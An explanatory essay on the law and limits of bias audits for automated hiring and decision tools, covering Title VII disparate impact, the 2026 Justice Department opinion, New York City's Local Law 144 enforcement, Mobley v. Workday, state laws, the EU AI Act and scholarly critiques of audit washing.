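The Supreme Court first applied Title VII to unintended effects in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required workers to have a high school education or pass an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to performance in the jobs, and both disadvantaged Black workers. Congress set out the order of proof when it amended the statute in 1991. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, criticizes disparate-impact doctrine but summarizes it clearly in three steps.

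| Step | Who must prove it | What they must prove | What a bias audit contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact | The applicant | A particular practice causes a disparate impact | The size of the gap, if the audit covers the right job and period |
| Job-relatedness | The employer | The practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity | Nothing |
| Less discriminatory alternative | The applicant | The employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact | Nothing, unless the auditor also tested other models |

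Suppose a screening model for one sales job advances 50% of men and 35% of women, a ratio of 0.70. A rejected woman could use that ratio at the first step. The employer would then need evidence that the scores predict something the job requires, such as sales. Even then, she could win by showing that the employer had refused to use a version that omits employment gaps, predicts sales just as well, and advances 48% of men and 43% of women, a ratio of 0.90. A standard audit report would contain only the 0.70 ratio.

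An audit may not be enough even for the first step, because the applicant has to show what caused the gap. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, the Supreme Court held that the workers could not just compare the racial make-up of two groups of workers, but had to identify the specific practice responsible for the difference. Software makes this easier in one respect, since an auditor can count the people it removed before any recruiter saw them.

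It is less clear whether the challenged practice is the whole model or one of its inputs. The 1991 amendments to Title VII let a court treat a decision process as a single practice if nobody can separate its elements for analysis. An applicant may therefore be able to challenge an opaque model as a whole, but may have to single out one input to a simple formula, such as gaps in work history.

The third step makes the developer's own files unusually important. A vendor that searches for models with smaller disparities, as pymetrics did, creates a record of the alternatives. The employer can use that record in its defense if it chose the best of them, and otherwise the applicant can use it as evidence.

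### How federal policy has changed

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order whose stated aim is "to eliminate the use of disparate impact liability in all contexts", as quoted in *Executive Order 14281*, a summary by the law firm Taft. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), argues that the doctrine violates the guarantee of equal treatment because it requires race-oriented policies to rebalance outcomes.

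The order tells federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. It also directs the attorney general to examine whether federal authority overrides state disparate-impact laws, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*, which opposes the policy, adds that the order pushed agencies to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift existing consent decrees. A president can redirect agencies this way but cannot repeal a statute.

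The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on 9 June 2026, in reply to a question from the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. The argument runs as follows:

1. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, or to press others into doing so.
2. Nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group. An employer that can be liable for effects alone therefore has a reason to make decisions by race.
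3. To avoid that conflict, courts should read Title VII as a means of detecting probable intentional discrimination.

The order of proof would change in three ways. An employer would have to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and the law would presume that selection procedures are job related. Applicants would have to show from the start that the practice itself, not some outside factor, caused the gap. They would also need specific evidence of an available alternative that works equally well.

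For a hiring screener, the change at the second step matters most. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer whose screener has adverse impact generally needs a validation study. Under the opinion, a screener trained on prejudiced recruiters' decisions might pass because it saves the recruiters time. The opinion responds to a real problem, since an employer that monitors its ratios may be tempted to hire by race. But its remedy is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the Court wrote that a lack of discriminatory intent does not redeem a practice that works as a built-in obstacle. The opinion also concedes that Congress accepted that interpretation in 1991.

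Lawyers disagree about whom the DOJ opinion binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, which had already stopped investigating disparate impact, while the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies. Neither treats it as a court ruling. Djuric (2026), in *DOJ concludes disparate-impact liability guidelines under Title VII are unconstitutional*, warns that it cannot protect employers from liability, and the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims are still possible. Applicants who sue will probably have to pay for the investigation that the EEOC no longer carries out.

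The commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to withdraw the guidelines, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. On the same day it voted to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex by job category each year. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) explains that the EEOC had used these reports to look for signs of discrimination. Ending the reports may complicate New York City's audit law, which takes its racial categories from them, although the city could define the categories itself.

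### Whether an employer may correct its model

An employer that finds a low ratio faces a second legal risk if it acts on the finding. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates did better than others. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping them would have made it liable for disparate impact.

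The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. On that view, a company that replaces its screener because the ratio for Black applicants is 0.70 could be liable to the white applicants who would have passed the old one.

*Ricci* itself gives employers more freedom to make changes before a test is used. The Court wrote that employers may consider beforehand how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity. New Haven discarded its exam results after the firefighters had already studied for and taken the exam. A company that drops an irrelevant input before using its model on anyone is in a much better position.

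The 1991 amendments to Title VII forbid employers to use different cut-off scores, or to adjust the scores on employment tests, by race or sex. This rules out, at least in American hiring, a correction that the research on biased labels recommends. Reweighting the training data applies the same formula and threshold to every applicant but uses group membership to produce them, so its legality is less certain. A company that wants to correct a model should write down its job-related reasons, for example that a gap in employment doesn't predict sales, and keep the evidence.

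### How New York City enforces its audit law

Local Law 144 requires much less. An employer needs a recent independent audit, a published summary and a notice to candidates. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day, so a violation lasting a month could cost about $45,000. That might persuade a small employer to comply, but only if it expects the city to notice the violation.

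In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DCWP, which enforces the law, had found one problem in a review of 32 companies. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The difference shows that two sets of officials can look for the same public documents and reach very different results. It doesn't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law, because the auditors counted instances rather than companies.

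Complaints did not make up for weak enforcement. Employsome reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's general hotline, failed, and that callers with such complaints risked being sent to the wrong agency. A more basic problem, according to the Comptroller's announcement reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), was that DCWP had trouble finding violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Complaints are unlikely to expose these cases, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to call.

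DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the audit's finding that enforcement was "ineffective" and expects a stricter approach. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that DCWP committed to adopting most of them. The city council has since passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how automated tools affect employees. The study may lead to better rules but does not itself require employers to publish audits.

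### When employers decide whether the law applies

Even an active inspector would struggle to apply the law's definition of a covered tool. Under DCWP's rule, software is covered only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. This means the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgment.

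Suppose an employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight in its decisions and gives work experience and a recruiter's rating 30% each, and nobody outside the company can see the weights. The law covers the tool because its score counts for more than any other criterion. If the employer changes the weights to one third each, the law may no longer apply, even though the same software still scores the same people.

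Investigators working with Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers called this result "null compliance". An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no report broke the law, used no such software, or decided that its software fell outside the definition.

The uncertainty also gives employers an incentive to decide they are exempt and publish nothing, because an audit with a ratio of 0.6 would give applicants evidence for a lawsuit. The city could reduce this incentive by requiring every employer that uses scoring software to register it and state why the law does or does not apply. An inspector could then check the reason.

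### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American lawsuit over AI hiring tools is against a vendor, the software company Workday. Derek Mobley sued it in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its platform, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for the Northern District of California let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. If he succeeds, a vendor could be liable for discrimination even when its customers make the final hiring decisions.

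In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must choose to join. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday is based there, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports. The plaintiffs then asked for a class action, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). A class action would cover everyone who fits the description without their having to join.

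Workday opposed that request on 10 November 2026 and moved to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that:

- its customers, and not Workday, decided whom to reject
- the three features at issue came from two different companies, used different training data, and worked only if a customer switched them on
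- for the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored or screened them
- the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from the employers contained none, and gave no opinion on causation.

The last two points, both about records, are serious. People who were never scored cannot attribute their outcomes to a score, and nobody can compare age groups without data on age. But missing records do not show that the tools were fair. Local Law 144 would not have filled this gap either, because it does not require audits to cover age.

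Workday also argues that the applicants' written statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect. If a feature raised the rejection rate for older applicants from 90% to 95%, it would halve their chances of being selected, but rejected applicants at both groups of employers would still give the same accounts. Only a comparison of selection rates by age, with and without the feature, would show the difference.

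Lin has scheduled a hearing on both motions for 9 March 2027. If Lin decertified the age collective, its members would have to sue individually, which few could afford to do over one lost application. The court has not ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### California, Colorado and Connecticut

State law matters more to American employers now that federal agencies have pulled back. One of California's two sets of rules, issued by its Civil Rights Council, has explicitly applied the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems since 1 October 2025 and requires employers to keep related records for four years. Evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim or defence. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found, and how the employer responded.

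This is a sensible way to treat audits because an employer that tested each position, found a low ratio in one and corrected it would have useful evidence to present, unlike one that commissioned an audit based on random scores.

California's privacy regulator has separate rules for businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring and lending. By 1 January 2027, these businesses must notify people beforehand, explain on request how the technology reached its result and, with exceptions, let people opt out. However, the rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision making. A company can avoid them by assigning a human reviewer who understands the output and has the authority to change the decision. The experiments on reviewers showed that such a person may still follow a biased recommendation.

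Colorado's 2024 act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and users to carry out impact assessments. The legislature first postponed the act from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new act relies on notices, explanations of adverse decisions, and opportunities to correct data and ask for human review. Job applicants will learn more about their own cases than before, but the act does not require employers to assess a system's effects on groups.

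Connecticut took a different approach in its Senate Bill 5. Mills reports that, from 1 October 2026, employers there may not defend against discrimination claims by arguing that AI produced the disparity. The provision doesn't make every disparity unlawful, so applicants still have to prove discrimination. Illinois amendments in force since 1 January 2026 prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment and also require notice (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

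### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classifies systems for recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, with a few exceptions. It places most duties on the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

| Duty | What the provider must do | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete | How representative is sufficient |
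| Bias checks | Examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them | Which measure to use and how large a gap is acceptable |
| Transparency | Tell users about the system's accuracy and limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups | When group figures are appropriate |
| Records and oversight | Make the system log events, and design it so that people can oversee it | Whether oversight corrects mistakes |

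The data duties cover more than an American audit of selection rates, because they include how the provider collected and labelled its data. A provider that trained a screening tool on recruiters' decisions should have to consider whether the recruiters discriminated. The Act also allows providers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. This removes part of the obstacle that European privacy law creates for auditors.

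For hiring, credit and benefits systems, the EU AI Act lets the provider carry out its own conformity assessment without an outside body. The provider must keep technical documentation, which regulators can demand but applicants have no general right to see. Regulators can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies.

Organisations that use high-risk systems must tell people when those systems help make decisions about them, and employers must inform workers before introducing one at work. Public bodies and lenders must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use.

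These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and benefits systems. The date for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason to launch early and limit later changes. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

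European equality law already applies, including to employers. It prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Like American disparate-impact law, it requires evidence about the decisions themselves. Documentation that satisfies the AI Act may help an employer justify a practice, but it can't replace the justification.

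### Rights to an explanation

The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that organisations base on the output of high-risk systems, and it covers most kinds of these systems. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Since the right depends on the high-risk classification, it will probably have little practical force before December 2027.

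Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this requirement in a case about an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in a form the person can understand, and that providing a formula is not enough. It suggested that explaining how much the result would have changed with different personal data might be sufficient.

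That suggestion supports rerunning the model with one input changed, which is generally more reliable than a feature attribution. But the resulting explanation, like the lender's advice on income, would not show an applicant how the system treats other groups.

American lenders have a narrower duty. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't specific enough. The reasons must also be accurate, so a lender risks violating the rule if its software lists an input that played little part in the decision. Federal law gives job applicants no comparable general right, and neither Regulation B nor the GDPR entitles rejected applicants to know the selection rates for their group.

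### Whether an audit protects against liability

A compliant organisation has proved different things to different people, depending on the law.

| Law | What the organisation must show | To whom | What an audit achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | A recent audit, a published summary and notices | The city and the public | Meets the audit requirement, whatever the ratios |
| Title VII | The practice is job related, if an applicant proves adverse impact | A court | Supplies evidence for either side |
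| California's employment rules | The same kind of justification, with testing as relevant evidence | A state agency or court | Helps or harms, depending on its quality and the response |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Documented checks of data, bias and performance | The provider itself, then regulators on request | Can form part of the file |
| EU equality law | An objective justification, once there is evidence of disadvantage | A court or tribunal | Supplies evidence for either side |

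When a law requires a procedure, an employer knows in advance what to do, an inspector can check a website in minutes, and researchers and applicants have published numbers to start from. Gerchick and colleagues could not have found the errors in New York's audits if the city had not required employers to publish the audits. But an employer can meet such a requirement without making its decisions any fairer.

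Laws that regulate outcomes address the harm more directly, but they usually take effect after it has occurred and depend on someone bringing a case. That person needs records and an expert, and the case takes several years. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, the parties are still arguing about who may join him. A legislature can combine the approaches, as California did by making the quality of testing relevant in a discrimination case.

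None of the laws in the table makes an audit a complete defence to a discrimination claim. A good audit of the right positions can defeat the claim that adverse impact exists and help an employer show that it acted responsibly. An audit can also show that the employer knew of a disparity, so some companies ask their lawyers to commission it in the hope that legal privilege will keep the results confidential. But a company that cites a privileged audit in its defence risks having to disclose all of it.

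## What an audit result justifies saying

A company's public claims about fairness can themselves create legal risk. In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software for home security systems. The FTC alleged that the company had advertised its software as having zero gender or racial bias without evidence. IntelliVision settled, and the FTC later finalised the order. According to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech’s Unbacked Claims* (2024), the proposed terms barred further claims of this kind without "competent and reliable testing". In guidance from the same month, the FTC (2024) told companies that they need proof when they make such a claim, and that testing afterwards isn't enough.

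The case ended without a ruling on how much testing would have been enough. Some scholars doubt that any test of a decision system could support such a claim.

### An accurate system in an unequal society

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that a system can pass the usual tests and still be unjust. His argument has three premises:

1. Fairness measures examine only the inputs and outputs of a particular decision.
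2. Discrimination elsewhere in society can create real differences between groups in whatever the system predicts.
3. The decision can deepen those differences by punishing people or denying them a benefit.

Green imagines a tool that predicts without error which defendants will reoffend. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so a perfect tool would rate those shares high risk. Its false positive and false negative rates would be zero for both groups. But if judges jailed everyone it rated high risk, they would detain Black defendants at 1.3 times the rate for White defendants. In Green's view, this would punish Black communities for conditions that discrimination created. Detention before trial also makes a conviction more likely and harms later job prospects.

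Selection rates and error rates clearly measure one decision at a time. Green's claim about the causes of crime is harder to establish, and he relies on other research to support it. He argues that the difference in risk is real and not only a result of uneven policing. If he is wrong, the recorded outcomes are biased, and a tool that predicted them perfectly would still pass the same tests.

Northpointe defended COMPAS by arguing that unequal error rates are a natural result of scoring groups with different levels of risk. That answers the charge that the scores are inaccurate, but Green's objection applies even to perfect scores. A more practical reply to Green is that a judge has to decide about a defendant today and can't wait for better schools and housing.

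Green argues that governments can also change what follows from the decision. He reports that several American jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and observed no rise in reoffending. He still considers the ordinary measures appropriate when the differences in the data do not reflect social hierarchy and the decision does not make such a hierarchy worse. An auditor who accepts his argument can therefore keep measuring, but can't treat a good result as proof of justice.

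### Measures that accept past decisions

Green's perfect tool passes because error measures compare decisions with recorded outcomes. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call a fairness measure "bias preserving" if a model that reproduced its labels without error would always satisfy it. Equal error rates, equal predictive value and calibration are all bias preserving. Equal selection rates are not, because a perfect copy of the recruiters in the hiring example would still advance 50% of men and 40% of women.

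Wachter and colleagues count 13 of the 20 fairness measures in a 2018 review as bias preserving. Their table marks 11 of them that way without reservation. The other two qualify only if a model can predict perfectly without using race or sex directly.

In 2020, when the pandemic prevented school-leaving exams, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that adjusted students' grades to match their schools' past results. Strong students at weaker schools received lower marks than they deserved, which disproportionately affected Black, Asian and minority ethnic students. The algorithm had reproduced the historical pattern as its designers intended. After a public outcry, officials raised marks in line with teachers' predictions, but this did not address why some schools had done worse.

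Wachter and colleagues argue that European equality law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as prevent new discrimination. They conclude that an organisation that uses a bias-preserving measure to make decisions in a field with a known disparity should have to justify preserving that disparity. Legal scholars broadly agree about the law's aim but disagree about how much it requires organisations to do. The argument also assumes that some existing inequality is wrong, and Wachter and colleagues accept that a reader who rejects this assumption can reject the conclusion.

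The term "bias preserving" is slightly stronger than its definition. A measure that a perfect copy of past decisions can satisfy will fail to detect the copied bias, but other models may satisfy it too. For example, equal true positive rates are classed as bias preserving, yet requiring them can recover the right model from biased labels under the conditions that Blum and Stangl identified. Such a measure is misleading when a company cites it as evidence of fairness without checking the labels.

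Equal selection rates can also cause harm. Wachter and colleagues warn that a bank which lends to every group at the same rate, regardless of income, may bankrupt people who can't repay. They favour comparing people who are alike on a relevant factor, such as salary, and publishing the choice of factor so that others can dispute it. A developer could still choose a factor that hides a disparity. If an employer compared men and women only within groups with equally long employment gaps, the screener that rejected everyone with a gap would appear to treat the sexes identically.

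### How a procedure becomes proof

The legal scholar and sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s. The laws were vague about how to comply, so employers set up visible structures, such as equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Some had little effect on discrimination, a pattern known as symbolic compliance. Over time, lawyers and judges began to treat the structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law.

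In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) studied a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of a procedure that an employer had not discriminated. In a 2000 case, a federal court in New York wrote that "any reasonable policy will do" when it accepted a harassment policy that told an employee to complain first to her supervisor, the alleged harasser.

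*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same sample to study who won. It estimated that each structure a judge accepted without examination cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two thirds. An employee's even chance of winning would fall to about 25%. A structure the judge had examined and found adequate cut the odds by about 70%, so an unexamined structure helped the employer almost as much as one found adequate.

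The study doesn't establish that the procedures changed the judges' minds. A judge may reach a decision first and mention the grievance procedure afterwards, or may examine procedures less carefully when the employee's case is weak. But the association persisted when the researchers compared opinions by the same judge. It was also stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, so it can't be explained by conservative judges looking for an excuse to rule for employers.

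Krieger and colleagues reconstruct the judges' reasoning as follows: employers with formal procedures are rational and fair, this employer has formal procedures, and therefore this employer did not discriminate. The first premise is the weak point, because some procedures work and others don't. They cite evidence that goals and timetables for hiring or promotion increased the number of women and minorities in management when someone held the employer accountable for them, while diversity training and networking programmes did little.

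The same argument would be just as weak if "a bias audit" replaced "formal procedures". We don't know whether judges will accept it, since the sample ends decades before audits of hiring software began. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) warns that AI review committees and documentation can become symbolic in the same way if they don't affect product decisions.

Judges may examine software more closely. Edelman and colleagues found uncritical acceptance most likely when judges had to rule on something they couldn't observe, such as an employer's intent. A gap in selection rates is observable, so a judge in a disparate-impact case has less need to rely on the fact that an audit was done. Courts would lose part of that advantage if they adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's view of Title VII as a means of detecting intent.

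### Whether audits protect harmful systems

*Fairness Audits as Theater* (ICLR Blogposts) extends the charge beyond the courts. It argues that when a company cites its paid auditor's report as evidence of diligence, regulators and the public ask fewer questions, and the system stays in use unchanged but with a better reputation.

Other researchers call this "audit washing". *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, adds that a published standard can contribute to audit washing if inadequate audits technically comply with it. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which presents a more efficient way to test language models for disparities, warns that companies might apply its method only to measures on which they already do well.

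The incentives are real, but *Fairness Audits as Theater* does not show that audits reduce scrutiny, because it does not compare what happened with what would have happened without them. Its case histories are also unreliable. For example, it says the false positive rate under COMPAS was 45% higher for Black defendants than for White defendants, when it was nearly double.

New York's experience is mixed. Publishing figures allowed Gerchick and colleagues to scrutinize them further, but nobody can check a bare statement that a tool "passed". The charge of false legitimacy is most convincing when applied to such statements.

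### The case for auditing

A defender of audits need not claim that they prove fairness. The more modest argument is that decisions will be fairer with audits than without them, for four reasons:

- audits create records that outsiders can test
- some of those tests find real faults
- exposure gives organisations a reason to correct the faults
- the usual alternative is a human decision maker, who may also be biased and is harder to test.

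The benefit of public records depends on publication, and most of the New York employers that Wright and colleagues checked had posted no audit.

There is better evidence that audits find real faults. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes several cases. After people criticized its photo-cropping software, Twitter released the code, offered prizes for finding biases in it and stopped using it for most previews. In the Gender Shades study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial facial recognition systems on a diverse set of faces and exposed a bias. In the Netherlands, audits revealed that a simple risk profile for checking student grants had a discriminatory impact, and the people affected obtained redress.

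These successes show that auditing can work, but not how often, because most audits are internal and their results may never become public. The Dutch correction also came late for many students, since the agency had used its profile from 2012 to 2023.

Exposing bias may not be enough to get it corrected. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) explains that accountability requires an organisation to answer to a forum, a body with both insight into the organisation's actions and the power to impose sanctions. An audit supplies only the insight. Twitter's users could see the cropped photographs and complain, but rejected job applicants may not know that software scored them.

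Critics of algorithms supply some of the best evidence that people are biased too. Wachter and colleagues cite an experiment in which science faculty assessed identical résumés for a laboratory job, and rated the applicant as less competent and offered a lower salary when the résumé had a woman's name.

Replacing such assessors with software does not remove human judgment. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) warns against equating "algorithmic" with "objective", since people choose the outcome to predict, the inputs and the training sample. But these choices can leave a record for an auditor to inspect. Claiming that software is fairer than people still requires testing both, as Amsterdam tried to do with Smart Check and the city's caseworkers.

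### What procedure is worth in itself

Notice, reasons and a chance to appeal have value even when the decision is correct. An applicant who lacks a required qualification loses nothing through the software's judgment, but she still has an interest in knowing how the company assessed her and in correcting errors in her file. The critics and the defenders agree on this. *Fairness Audits as Theater* proposes that audits check whether people can learn about a system, understand it, challenge its decisions and get a remedy.

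Good procedure can produce unequal results. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 100 people from each of two groups, and everyone has the same right to appeal. If 30 people from the first group appeal and only 10 from the second, and reviewers correctly reverse all of these decisions, 70 wrongful rejections remain in the first group and 90 in the second. The appeals helped 40 people but also created a gap in wrongful rejections that the system did not have. An organisation should still offer appeals, then find out why so few people in the second group used them.

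### From a rate to a claim of fairness

Much of the dispute between critics and defenders is about which conclusions an audit result can support. The table lists possible claims about the hiring screener. Each claim generally needs its own evidence as well as the evidence for the claims above it.

| Claim | Added evidence |
|---|---|
| The screener advanced 50% of the men and 40% of the women in this sample | The counts, the threshold, the model version and the source of the applications |
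| It selects men and women at similar rates among current applicants for this job | A recent, representative sample for the job, bounds for applicants of unknown sex, and a margin of error |
| It is equally likely to miss suitable men and suitable women | Outcomes that don't depend on the recruiters' judgment, including for some rejected applicants |
| Sex does not affect the scores, directly or through proxies | Paired tests, and a search for inputs that stand in for sex |
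| Any remaining gap is justified | Proof that the scores predict performance in the job, and a search for an equally good screener with a smaller gap |
| The company treats applicants fairly | Overrides, appeals and final hires by group, and notices and reasons that applicants can use |
| This system is fair | A defence of the chosen standard of fairness, of using a screener at all, and of its effect on people who are already disadvantaged |

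Pymetrics had good evidence about its reference group, for example, but that evidence did not extend to the applicants for each position.

Establishing a fault takes less evidence than ruling one out. A single sound test can show that the screener passes over suitable women more often than suitable men. A clean result covers only the faults and groups the auditor looked for, and even those faults can go undetected in a small sample. With 100 applicants of each sex, the z-test would miss a true gap of 14 percentage points about half the time.

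The final claim in the table depends on a moral argument as well as data. Green would ask whether the screener adds to an existing disadvantage, and Wachter and colleagues would ask why the company accepted its recruiters' past decisions as the standard. A company that doesn't want to defend its answers to these questions could make a comparative claim instead, such as "the screener misses fewer suitable women than our recruiters did". The company would need independent judgments of the same applications to support this claim.

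### Rewriting a claim of zero bias

Suppose the company advertises that "an independent audit found zero gender bias in our hiring software". With the figures from the hiring example, an accurate statement would be:

> We tested the screener on 100 past applications from men and 100 from women. At our threshold of 0.5, it advanced 50% of the men and 40% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.80. Allowing for chance, the gap among similar applicants could be anywhere from 24 percentage points in men's favour to 4 points in women's. Of the applicants our recruiters had called for interview, the screener rejected 20% of the men and 30% of the women. We have not checked whether the recruiters' decisions were biased, or whether the scores predict performance in the job. We did not test for differences by race, age or disability.

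A marketing department will want a shorter version, such as "In a test on 200 past applications, women advanced at 80% of the rate for men". This is accurate and fits on a careers page, with a link to the full statement. The auditor can add a contract term that lets the client publish either version but not shorten it to "audited for bias".
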